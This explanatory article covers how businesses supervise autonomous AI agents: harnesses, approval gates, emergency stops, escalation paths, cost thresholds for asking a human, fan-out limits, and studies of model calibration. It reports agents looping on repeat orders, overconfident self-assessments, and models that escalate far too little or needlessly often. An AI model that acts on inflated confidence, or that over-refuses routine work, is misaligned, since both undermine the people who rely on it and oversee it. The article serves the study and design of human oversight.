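# Supervising autonomous AI agents in business: review dashboards, written feedback, emergency stops and escalation to a human manager

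## Agents that run business work, and the people who supervise them

Supervising AI agents in business covers how people direct, check and stop AI systems that work on a company's behalf. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it act as well as answer, for example by sending messages, changing records or making payments. It can pay a customer's refund, whereas a chatbot only explains how to claim one. Companies now give agents customer service, purchasing, programming and sometimes a whole small business to run, often without anyone reviewing each action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) distinguishes agents from older software by their ability to choose their own steps instead of following a script. This also changes the employee's job, which Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, describe as directing the agent and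 answering for it rather than just using it.

A model on its own produces only text. It acts through a harness, the ordinary software that passes it information and carries out the actions it requests. When the model writes a request to look up an order, for example, the harness looks it up. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also counts keeping track of unfinished work among the harness's functions, and distinguishes the harness from the environment, the world in which the task takes place. Anthropic uses the word only for the instructions and guardrails under which the model works. The wider sense is more useful for supervision because a rule in the harness applies whatever the model writes, even if it has misread an instruction.

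An agent team is a group of agents that divide a job among themselves, often with one agent assigning work to the others. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) gives three reasons for dividing the work: specialisation, cheaper computing and the limited context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. An agent that deals only with refunds, for example, needn't fill its context window with supplier catalogues.

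### A shop with three agents

An invented online shop sells kitchenware and uses three AI agents. The message agent answers customers and assigns work to the refund agent, which checks claims and pays refunds. The purchasing agent orders stock. One human manager is responsible for all three. Under the limits she has set in the harness, the refund agent may pay up to €50, the purchasing agent may place orders up to €500, and anything larger needs her approval.

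A customer writes that her €38 kettle arrived with a cracked lid. The agent handling her complaint follows a cycle that Bolin (2026) describes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* for Codex, the coding agent he works on at OpenAI. The harness sends the model a text containing the customer's message, the manager's instructions and a list of available tools. The model responds with either a request to use a tool or a finished message. Here it requests the order record. The harness fetches the record, adds it to the text and sends the full text back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message without requesting another tool.

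The kettle claim takes seven requests. The message agent looks up the order, opens the customer's photograph and hands the claim to the refund agent. The refund agent searches for earlier refunds to the same customer, finds none, and requests a payment of €38. The harness compares the amount with the limit and passes the request on, but the payment company rejects it because the card has expired. Shop credit would be quick, but the manager's instructions forbid it unless the customer agrees. So the refund agent hands the case back, and the message agent writes to ask the customer how she would like to be refunded.

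All of this takes perhaps a minute, and no person has seen any of it. It leaves behind a trace, the step-by-step record of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) points out that without such records nobody can audit an agent or find out why it went wrong.

### Four ways for the manager to stay in charge

The manager begins her day at the review dashboard, a screen that shows what agents have done, what they are doing and which actions need approval. It lists yesterday's 150 conversations and a €900 order for frying pans. The order is being held at an approval gate, a point where the harness stops an action until a person allows it. She clicks on the kettle case to open its trace. Raw traces are hard to read, and Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in the companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety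 research, advise developers to combine plan summaries and tool records into a coherent account of each stage.

After reading the kettle case, she decides she would have offered a spare lid, so she writes in her feedback, "When only the lid is broken, offer a new lid before a refund." If she leaves this as a remark in one conversation, it lasts only while that conversation stays in the context window. When a conversation grows too long, Codex, for example, replaces it with a shorter version that may not preserve the remark. It is safer to put the feedback in the standing instructions, which are written rules that the harness gives the agent again at every session.

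In the afternoon a supplier's website starts returning an error after each order, even though it has accepted the order. The purchasing agent reads the error and keeps reordering the same 40 saucepans. Every order is below €500, so no gate holds it. The manager notices the orders piling up and presses the emergency stop, a control that immediately halts an agent or agent team outside the normal way of ending its work. A good stop leaves the shop in a safe state, meaning that the stopped system does no further harm and can be inspected and restarted. No more orders go out, no refund is left half paid, and the traces are preserved. But the saucepans already ordered will still arrive. A halt alone is therefore not enough under Bengio and colleagues' definition, which requires that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent be unable to tamper with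 the controls.

That evening a customer writes that a pan handle came loose, she burned her hand, and she has spoken to a lawyer. The message agent has no rule for this, so it escalates, which means it hands the question or decision to a person instead of acting on its own judgement. The shop needs a fixed escalation path that specifies who receives the question, what it must contain, how long the agent waits, and what happens if nobody answers. Here the agent sends the question to the manager's phone with the customer's message, the order and a draft reply. If she doesn't answer within two hours, the question goes to her deputy. If neither responds, the agent sends the customer an acknowledgement and does nothing else.

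The manager opens the review dashboard, writes the feedback and presses the emergency stop, but the agent starts an escalation. (Neither starts an approval gate, which the harness triggers by rule.) The manager's three controls therefore do little when she is away, while escalation does nothing when the agent doesn't suspect a problem. The purchasing agent didn't suspect one because everything it had read indicated that each order had failed. How far a business can rely on escalation thus depends partly on calibration, the match between how sure an agent is and how often it is right. *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, from Atlassian, the company that makes the project tracker Jira, recommends that businesses write the escalation triggers themselves (missing information, a change above a set size, a policy boundary) rather than rely on the agent's judgement of its own confidence.

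### Checking before, during or after

A person in the loop approves each action before the agent takes it, as with the €900 order. A person on the loop watches the agent act and can step in, as the manager did with the saucepans. In batch review, she reads finished work in bulk, such as 30 closed conversations picked at random every Friday. Atlassian classes such checks as "out of the loop" and recommends them for low-risk work that is easy to undo, with prior approval for actions that are hard to reverse. A business can mix all three because, as Zhou and colleagues observe, operators can vary an agent's autonomy by task and by tool.

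Approving every request would take the manager hours each day. If each of the shop's 150 daily conversations takes seven requests, as the kettle conversation did, she has 1,050 approvals to make, which take five hours and fifty minutes at 20 seconds each. If the harness lets lookups and handovers through and holds only payments and outgoing messages, 300 approvals remain, which take an hour and forty minutes, not counting the purchasing agent's orders. At night, the agents have to wait for her to wake up. Approving every step also keeps fan-out low. Fan-out is the number of agents or machines one person can supervise without leaving any idle.

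Refunds are short jobs, but a coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, according to Bolin. Luo and Leon-Garcia cite a Codex run that lasted 25 hours. Bengio and colleagues say that approving each action becomes impossible once the chains of action grow long and complex.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers some experimental support. Paid testers worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. They refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published the figures in support of a product that replaces those prompts, and the testers were not protecting their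 own code, so both percentages may be lower than in ordinary work. The decline is more informative than either percentage, although hired testers may also tire faster. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can also affect reviewers who are alert.

One alternative to approving each step is to approve a plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode where the user reads, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent carries it out. This focuses attention on the decisions people care about, but the plan is written before the results are known. A plan for the kettle would not have mentioned an expired card. Another alternative is auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without a person allowing each action. In August 2026, Anthropic made a version of it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its subscription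 plans, with a second automatic check that screens each action and blocks those it classes as risky.

### The stop button and the andon cord

The emergency stop comes from factory machinery, where a red button within the operator's reach halts the machine whatever its program is doing. Safety standards sort these stops into categories by how and when the power goes off. The design relies on someone being nearby who can see the trouble.

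Toyota's andon cord is a closer precedent for escalation. *Andon* is Japanese for "lamp". The Lean Enterprise Institute describes a signboard above the production line that lights up a workstation's number when a worker pulls a cord or a machine's sensor detects a fault. The light summons the team leader. In O'Reilly's *Glossary of Major Terms*, from Taiichi Ohno's book on the Toyota production system, green means the line is running normally, yellow means a worker is calling for help, and red means the line has stopped.

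Toyota UK's *Andon* states that every worker may stop production over a threat to quality. In the Toyota booklet that Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) examines, the line keeps running to a fixed position after a worker pulls the cord, which gives the supervisor time to get there and help. It stops only if the problem is still unsolved at that point. This procedure is a complete escalation path, with a named recipient, a deadline, and a safe outcome if help comes too late.

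Toyota also builds machines that stop themselves when something abnormal occurs, so that nobody has to watch them all the time. The shop could copy this with a harness rule that halts purchasing after the third identical order. It is harder to copy the andon cord, which workers pull to stop the line. Ohno's glossary urges workers not to be afraid to stop the line, and Anthropic faces a similar problem in training its models to stop when they should. An agent that stops at every question loses most of its usefulness, but one that always pushes on will misread what people wanted. A worker on the line can usually see a badly fitted door, but whether an agent can tell that it has a problem needs to be tested, including in Andon Labs' trial businesses.

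### What kinds of evidence there are

The evidence on how well these means of supervision work comes from very different places, and no single kind settles the matter.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | When asking beats acting, and how many agents one person can handle, under stated assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold in a real office |
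| Tests of agents | How often an agent asks when the tester knows that it should | How it behaves amid the mess of a working business |
| Experiments with reviewers | What makes people catch more or fewer errors | How people act when the money or the code is their own |
| Usage records | What large numbers of users do day to day | Whether the actions they approved were sound |
| Trial businesses | How small problems build up over weeks of real trade | How typical one shop is |
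| Incident reports | How a failure unfolded and how long people took to stop it | How often failures happen, since many never come to light |
| Engineering practice | Which controls engineers can build, and where they put them | Whether anyone uses the controls in time |
| Surveys and law | What companies claim to have, and what legislators demand | What happens when an agent goes wrong on a Saturday night |

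## Theory: when an agent should ask, and how many agents one person can supervise

The message agent passed the burned-hand case to the manager because it had no rule for it. More often, an agent has a rule but is unsure how it applies. Whether it should ask depends on how likely it is to be right, how much a mistake would cost and how much a person's time costs. A business can use these to calculate a threshold for asking. A separate calculation, from research on robots, gives an upper limit on the number of agents one person can supervise.

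### The cost rule

Suppose the refund agent has decided what to do with a claim. Let p be the probability that the decision is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_l the cost of having a person review the case. If the agent acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so acting costs (1 − p)c_w on average. Asking costs c_l either way. The agent should therefore ask when

(1 − p)c_w > c_l, or equivalently p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

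DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold minimizes expected cost if the agent is well calibrated. At the threshold, acting and asking have the same expected cost, so moving it in either direction sends some cases to the more expensive option. The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a mistake and the cost of a review. If a mistake costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%, whether the review costs €1 or €100.

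Suppose the average refund mistake in the kitchenware shop costs €200 and a review costs €6. The €200 is far more than the price of a kettle because it includes the loss of customers who leave after a wrongful refusal and the hours spent sorting out disputed payments. The agent should ask whenever it is less than 97% sure (1 − 6/200 = 0.97). At 96%, it should still ask, because acting would cost €8 on average, €2 more than a review.

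The rule is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case, meaning decline to classify it, as when a machine that reads postcodes sets an illegible envelope aside for a clerk. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a misclassification costing 1 and a rejection costing c. The system rejects a case when the most probable class has a probability of 1 − c or less. Setting c to 6/200 gives the shop's threshold of 0.97.

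In that version c can differ from case to case, which suits refunds. The agent can act at 85% confidence if a mistake over a cheap whisk costs €40, but it needs 99% if a mistake over a set of copper pans costs €600.

The agent can also be wrong to refuse a refund. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for two possible answers. With c at 0.2, the machine answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and declines to answer in between. For the shop, if both kinds of mistake cost €200, the agent pays when the claim is at least 97% likely to be genuine, refuses when it is less than 3% likely, and otherwise asks. If a wrongful refusal instead costs €600 because angry customers post reviews, the agent should refuse only below 1%.

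According to the same paper, the exact probability is often unnecessary. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. An agent's confidence estimate can therefore be rough as long as it falls on the correct side of the threshold, which is fairly easy when the threshold is 0.8 but much harder when it is 0.97.

### Reviewers who make mistakes, and the hours they need

So far we have assumed that the reviewer is always right. If she errs 2% of the time, asking costs €6 for her time plus 2% of €200 for her mistakes, or €10 in total. Acting is now cheaper whenever p is above 0.95. In general the threshold is q − c_l/c_w, where q is the probability that the reviewer gets the case right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives this formula for an agent that hands its work to a stronger model instead of a person, but the arithmetic is the same. If fatigue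 lowers the reviewer's accuracy to 90%, the threshold falls to 0.87, and asking is worthwhile in fewer cases.

The formula assumes that q is the same for all cases, but Shaikh's test gives reason to doubt that. A small coding model failed 97 of 257 programming tasks. The larger model that served as its helper solved 81% of all the tasks but only 54 of those 97, or 56%. Cases that are hard for the agent tend to be hard for the helper too. A reviewer who is right about 98% of all refunds might be right about only 85% of the doubtful ones, which would make the threshold for those 0.82. A business should therefore measure its reviewers' accuracy on the cases that agents send them, since a random sample will overstate it.

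To see what the threshold means for staffing, suppose the shop grows to 1,000 refunds a day and each review takes ten minutes, which costs €6 at €36 an hour. Suppose also that the agent is well calibrated, with a confidence of 99.5% on 700 refunds, 96% on 150, 90% on 100 and 70% on the remaining 50.

| When the agent asks | Reviews a day | Reviewer hours a day | Daily cost if reviewers never err | Daily cost if reviewers err 2% of the time |
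|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | €6,900 | €6,900 |
| Below 0.95 | 150 | 25 | €2,800 | €3,400 |
| Below 0.97 | 300 | 50 | €2,500 | €3,700 |
| Always | 1,000 | 167 | €6,000 | €10,000 |

The costs include the reviewers' time and the remaining mistakes. As the rule predicts, 0.97 is cheaper with perfect reviewers and 0.95 with fallible ones. Reviewing everything with fallible reviewers costs the most, even more than never asking, because they make 14 mistakes on the 700 easy refunds, where the agent alone would make three or four.

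Lowering the threshold by two percentage points halves the reviewers' hours only because the agent is 96% confident about 150 refunds. If its confidence were spread differently, the same change might save almost no time. To plan its staffing, a business therefore needs to know both the threshold and how many cases have confidence levels close to it.

### What moves the threshold

For an action that people can undo, the cost of a mistake is roughly the cost of undoing it. If the agent wrongly issues shop credit and the manager can cancel it at a cost of €10, the threshold is only 0.40 with a perfect reviewer. For a letter to the burned customer's lawyer, where a careless admission could cost €20,000, the threshold is 0.9997, and the shop would need many thousands of past letters to check whether its agent is that reliable. An approval gate on all such letters is a practical way to apply the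 rule here, since it needs no estimate of p.

Fewer actions can be undone than it seems. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the documentation for a platform factories use to run agents, classes an email to a customer as effectively irreversible because someone outside the company acts on it before anyone can take it back.

A spending limit caps c_w. The shop's €50 limit on refunds holds even when the agent badly misjudges its chance of being right, which no confidence threshold can guarantee. But the limit applies to each payment separately, and agents repeat their mistakes. Suppose the refund agent misreads the rule about broken lids and refunds 30 kettles at €38 each before the manager's Friday batch review. Counting only the money paid out, a single wrong refund would justify a threshold of 0.84. The whole run costs €1,140, and if one question at the start would have prevented it, the threshold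 for that question is 0.995. The agent should therefore be much more willing to ask about the first case of a new kind than about the thirtieth. A daily limit on total refunds would cap the loss if the agent doesn't ask.

Waiting adds to the cost of a review. If a customer writes at midnight and waiting until morning costs €10 in goodwill, asking the fallible reviewer costs €20 instead of €10, and the threshold drops to 0.90. HiveMQ suggests relaxing oversight for shifts when nobody is available. The cost rule supports this only to the extent that waiting costs more at night, since a wrong payment costs the same at any hour.

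All of these adjustments assume that the agent's reported confidence matches its true chance of being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias shifts the threshold by the same amount. High thresholds leave very little room for such bias. If an agent overrates itself by five points and asks when its reported confidence is below 0.97, it asks only when its true chance is below 0.92. When its true chance is 93%, it reports 98% and acts, which costs €14 on average, while a review would have cost €6. An agent that underrates itself by five points never reports more than 95%, so it asks about every refund.

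Besides being calibrated on average, the agent has to tell doubtful refunds from safe ones. In the example with 1,000 refunds, the agent is right 96.55% of the time. If it reported that probability for every refund, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to ask, because a threshold of 0.97 would send all 1,000 to a person and a threshold of 0.95 would send none. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate doubtful cases from safe ones.

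The worst case is an agent that is confidently wrong. Shaikh simulated this by giving some failing cases the same outward signs as successful ones. When 30% of failing cases were disguised this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help on 37% of cases instead of 47%. Changing the agent's threshold for asking cannot fix this problem. Tests are needed to show how well calibrated current models are.

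DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also name a limit of their model, which assumes that costs are known and fixed. The shop's €200 is a guess. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold is 0.94 if the true figure is €100 and 0.985 if it is €400. With the invented spread of refunds above, an agent using 0.985 would ask about the same 300 cases as one using 0.97, so a wrong guess may cost little. A wrong guess costs more when many cases lie between the threshold used and the correct one.

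### Asking as a stopping problem

An agent learns more about a case as it works, and at each step it can carry on or hand over, whereas the cost rule treats asking as a single decision at the end. Choosing when to hand over is an optimal-stopping problem. In Shaikh's version, a "junior" model keeps updating its estimated chance of success as it writes an answer, and can pass the task to a "senior" model at any point. Each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds of success by the probability of seeing that evidence if the junior's answer will be right, divided by the probability of seeing it if the answer will be wrong.

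The refund agent could do the same. Say it is 90% sure that a claim is sound, which is odds of 9 to 1. Acting now would cost €20 on average and asking the fallible reviewer would cost €10, so under the cost rule it should ask. But it could first look up the courier's damage report for ten cents. The report supports 90% of sound claims and 20% of unsound ones. If it supports this claim, the odds are multiplied by 4.5 and the estimate rises to 97.6%, high enough for the agent to act. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 53% and the agent asks the reviewer.

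The agent will see agreement 83% of the time. The expected cost, including possible mistakes, reviews and the lookup, is €5.80, compared with €10 for asking immediately. On average, the lookup leaves the estimate at 90%, but it is useful because it separates the claims that need a person from those that don't.

The best policy is calculated backwards from the last step. No more evidence can arrive then, so the agent compares acting with asking, and the threshold is q − c_l/c_w as before. At each earlier step, the agent compares asking now with the cost of one more step plus the average cost of the best choice afterwards. In Shaikh's simulation of a 40-step task, the threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 for almost the whole task and jumped to 0.75 at the end. A simpler rule that ignored the value of further evidence handed over 68% of tasks, compared with 40% under the best policy, and fewer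 of its final answers were right (93.4% against 96.0%). Shaikh built the simulation to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so the results confirm the calculation but are little evidence about real models.

The test on real coding models is more informative, though it used only one pair of models and one benchmark. The junior handed over whenever its running estimate fell below a fixed level. Handing over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, raised accuracy from 62% to about 75%. This took 30% less computing than reaching the same accuracy with a system that always let the junior finish before deciding. Because the level was fixed, the test didn't try the backward calculation. It does support the idea of gathering evidence, because the running estimate separated eventual successes from failures hardly better than chance early in a task and improved almost steadily until the end.

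For a business agent, the "end" should mean the last safe moment to ask, just before the first action that people can't easily undo. Shaikh's junior does no harm before it finishes because its steps only use computing time, but the refund agent can pay out money halfway through. Until that last safe moment, an agent that keeps looking things up will ask fewer and better questions, as long as the lookups are informative and use few resources. When further steps use many resources, the agent should hand over early.

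### The parts of an escalation path

The mathematics also leaves out some differences between a person and a senior model. Shaikh's senior model takes over at once and finishes the job, but a manager may be asleep, and she often replies with an instruction that the agent must then carry out. The escalation path has to cover the time between question and answer, and its designer can use the same costs to decide what it should contain.

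An agent choosing whom to ask has to weigh reliability against delay. Suppose the manager is right 99% of the time but takes hours to answer, and the wait costs €12. Her deputy is right 95% of the time, and the wait costs €1. If the review costs €6 and a mistake costs €200, the expected cost is €20 for asking the manager and €17 for asking the deputy. If a mistake costs €2,000, the expected cost is €38 for the manager and €107 for the deputy. The agent should therefore ask whoever answers fastest unless a mistake would be expensive enough to justify waiting for the more reliable person.

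The contents of the message determine how long the review takes and how often the reviewer gets it right. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends including the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and a history of the agent's actions. Shaikh's agent passes on much the same material, including its partial reasoning and the results of its tool calls, and Shaikh counts the senior model's rereading as part of the cost of asking. A person reads far more slowly than a model, so the shop's agent should put the proposed action, the amount and the point of doubt at the top and link to the full trace.

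The wording of an agent's request also matters. In one of HiveMQ's examples, the agent says "I adjusted the threshold" and asks whether this was appropriate, although it is still waiting for permission to make the change. A hurried reviewer could easily think there was nothing left to decide.

The message should also give a deadline and state what will happen if nobody answers. AWS lists approval workflows without timeouts as a common mistake, because agents stall indefinitely when reviewers are away. It recommends passing the question to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. The deadline has to leave the second reviewer enough time to answer while the answer is still useful. HiveMQ adds that when agents run on a schedule, questions from several runs pile up if the deadline is longer than the interval between runs.

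Vendors disagree most about what should happen when nobody replies. By default, HiveMQ's platform carries out the action after five minutes without a reply, as though a person had approved it, but its documentation recommends rejection for high-impact actions. The cost rule makes going ahead hard to justify as a general default, because an agent that follows the rule asks only when acting alone looks worse than a review. Getting no reply gives the agent no new information about the case. Going ahead makes sense only if leaving the action undone would do more harm than the likely mistake.

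When nobody replies, the safe default is whichever outcome has the lower expected cost, and that may be an action. In another of HiveMQ's examples, an agent asks to stop a production line because the product has failed quality checks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the platform rejects the request and the line keeps running. Say a needless stop costs €5,000, running on with a real fault costs €20,000 in scrap, and the agent is 60% sure of the fault. Stopping then has an expected cost of €2,000, and running on €12,000. Toyota's andon cord has the opposite default, so the line stops if nobody has solved the problem in time. What agents actually do when no reply comes would have to be observed in the trial businesses.

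Most companies won't calculate p for every action, and published guidance uses tiers instead. AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility into three groups: the agent acts alone, acts and notifies a person, or waits for approval. This is the cost rule with three levels of c_w and no p. The harness can enforce the tiers regardless of how confident the agent is, but even a confident agent has to wait when an action needs approval, so reviewers see easy cases as well as doubtful ones.

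HiveMQ moves an action to a stricter tier when the agent's confidence falls below a set level. Its sample settings use 0.95 for actions the agent may take alone. By the cost rule, with a perfect reviewer, that level is right only if a mistake costs 20 times as much as a review, so a company that copies the setting is assuming that ratio, probably without noticing.

### How many agents one person can supervise

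AWS also advises companies to monitor the length of the approval queue, which depends on how many agents share a reviewer. Researchers studied this problem with robots long before companies had AI agents. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the time a robot can work unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Comparing this neglect time with the time a person needs to put the robot right gives the fan-out:

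fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

If each of the shop's agents can work alone for 27 minutes and then needs three minutes of the manager's attention, the fan-out is 27/3 + 1, or 10. The "+ 1" is the agent she is dealing with while the other nine work. Giving ten agents three minutes each takes up all of her time in each 30-minute cycle.

That result assumes that agents need her one at a time and that she notices immediately. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of drone operators, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) add waiting time to the interaction time in the denominator. A drone may wait because the operator is dealing with another one or hasn't noticed that it needs help. They also count the time it takes to get one's bearings after switching drones as part of the interaction time.

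In the shop, the fan-out falls from 10 to 7.75 if the manager needs an extra minute to recall what each case is about. Adding an average wait of two minutes in the queue lowers it to 5.5, and adding three minutes before she notices a problem lowers it to 4. Cummings and Mitchell found drops of a similar size in a simulation where one operator supervised four drones on a mission against air defences. Including waiting times cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and failure to notice problems was the largest source of delay. Even with highly automated drones that needed the operator only for exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36%.

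Queues form well before a manager is busy all the time, because problems arrive in clusters. In the simplest textbook model, with random arrivals and handling times that vary around three minutes, a question waits three minutes on average when the manager is busy half the time. At 70% the average wait is seven minutes, and at 90% it is 27. Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying within that limit would take nine people on eight-hour shifts for the 50 hours of daily refund reviews, rather than the seven found by dividing 50 by eight and rounding up.

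Even the corrected formula gives only an upper limit, as Cummings and Mitchell stress. It treats waiting time as fixed, although each added agent makes the queue longer. It also assumes that the machines work independently, but the shop's message agent hands claims to the refund agent, so when one of them waits for the manager, the other may soon have nothing to do.

Neglect time is harder to measure for software than for a robot that stops at a tree. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot can move quickly towards its target and still be heading into a dead end. Similarly, the purchasing agent that kept reordering saucepans looked busy and effective the whole time. If the manager measured neglect time by how long an agent runs before it asks for help, an agent that never asks would have an infinite fan-out. The manager has to measure the time until a competent person would have wanted to step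 in, which requires reading traces.

Longer unattended runs don't always let a manager supervise more agents either. Olsen and Goodrich note that a more autonomous robot may take so much effort to instruct that the gain is lost. An agent that works for 54 minutes instead of 27 leaves a longer trace, and if the manager then needs nine minutes to understand it instead of three, the basic fan-out falls from 10 to 7. Better summaries on the review dashboard could therefore raise the number of agents she can supervise more than extra autonomy would.

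A business can also measure fan-out directly. Olsen and Goodrich suggest adding robots until the team's performance stops improving, or giving a person more robots than anyone could handle and counting how many are working effectively at once. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood use such measurements to calculate interaction effort, which is hard to observe because much of it is thinking. If each agent's cycle of activity lasts 30 minutes and an average of only six agents stay productive, each intervention takes about five minutes of the manager's capacity, even if the dashboard records three.

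The number of agents per person also affects the cost rule, because more agents mean a longer queue, and waiting raises the cost of each question. If the longer wait adds €4, the threshold with a fallible reviewer falls from 0.95 to 0.93, and the agents should act alone on refunds that a manager with fewer agents would have had time to check.

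## Tests of whether agents ask at the right moment

To follow the cost rule, an agent has to estimate its chance of being right and ask when that chance is too low. It can fail at either step, by mistaking a doubtful refund for a safe one or by recognizing the doubt and paying anyway. Researchers have tested the two steps separately. They have also built tasks with missing information to see whether agents notice the gap and ask about it.

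### Where models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested when models escalate, using large sets of recorded human decisions. A model predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would rate higher. It then received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. Each case included a hint about the prediction's likely reliability, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the hint to find the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they treat as the model's implied threshold.

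The table compares the thresholds with 75%, the correct threshold when a mistake costs four times as much as a review. The last column gives the cost ratio at which each threshold would be correct.

| Model | Implied threshold | Distance from 75% | A mistake would have to cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 22 points below | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 19 points below | 2.3 reviews |
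| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 6 points above | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 10 points above | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 16 points above | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 17 points above | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | more than 25 points above | no ratio fits |

A threshold over 100% means that the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were always right. Nobody had told the models any costs at this stage, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that replaces GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, from the same family, lowers its threshold by 38 points, probably without knowing it. The kitchenware shop needed a 97% threshold, given its costs. With GPT-5-mini's threshold, its refund agent would pay even when its chance of being right was only slightly above 50%.

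DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred the models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often they escalated. They removed the hint, recorded each model's escalation rate, and looked up which hinted accuracy had produced the same rate. If a model escalates 30% of cases without a hint, and also 30% when the hint implies 85% accuracy, its self-estimate is 85%. By this measure, the models' self-estimates were too high in 201 of 304 comparisons. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their real accuracy was between 75% and 80%. Individual estimates are rough because the method is indirect and some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as the hinted accuracy rose.

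Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its own accuracy was 80%, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments. A shop that has checked its agent's calibration on refunds therefore knows little about its calibration on supplier contracts.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested two changes to the prompting, which helped most when combined. They told the models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, gave them more room to reason, or did both, and counted how often each model made the choice that the cost rule favours. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 62% of cases with neither change, 64% with the costs stated, 62% with more reasoning and 79% with both. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 76% with the costs stated, 73% with more reasoning and 87% with both. The runs with more reasoning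 used only 50 cases per condition, compared with 250 in the other runs.

Training worked best. Qwen3.5-9B practised on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint and multiplied the error rate by the cost. It then chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases, even on the film ratings, which were not in its training. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and at a cost ratio of four it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The training had taught it to do the arithmetic, which ordinary software in the harness could do just as well, but not to estimate how likely it was to be right.

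### Whether agents can tell that they are failing

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents attempt 100 repairs to real software and asked a second agent, running on the same model, to estimate the chance that each repair worked. The average estimate was 73% with GPT-5.2-Codex, while the real success rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% with Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% with Claude Opus 4.5.

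A business could subtract a constant bias from the estimates. The more serious problem is that the estimates barely separated good repairs from bad ones. AUROC, the usual measure of separation, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Agents that reviewed a finished repair scored between 0.51 and 0.58. Agents that saw only the task, before any work began, scored slightly higher (0.53 to 0.64), though 100 tasks are too few to establish the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewing agent and distracts it from how hard the task was.

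Claude's average confidence estimate also fell during the work, from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on repairs that succeeded as on those that failed. A harness rule that escalates whenever confidence drops would have sent both kinds of repair to a person.

Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs worked better than asking whether the repair was correct. The share of failed repairs that it rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%, while the cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. But with GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs equally, and a statistical correction based on known outcomes gave better calibration. A company can make the same correction if it records its agent's stated confidence and later learns who was owed a refund.

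Shaikh used the probabilities a model computes while it writes, instead of asking the model for its confidence. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the small coding model's software logged how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, the probability of the token it chose, and the gap between the two highest probabilities. Shaikh combined running averages of these three signals into one estimate of success, whose AUROC rose from 0.51 at the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end.

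The probability was more widely spread in failing answers from about 5% of the way through. Between 25% and 55%, the difference disappeared and briefly reversed, because the probability was concentrated in some wrong answers and spread out in some right ones. The running estimate levelled off there instead of falling because it kept the earlier evidence. These were short programming exercises, so 0.76 isn't directly comparable with the scores for long repairs. Many commercial AI services withhold the probabilities or supply them only after the answer is complete, so many businesses that rent their models can't use this method.

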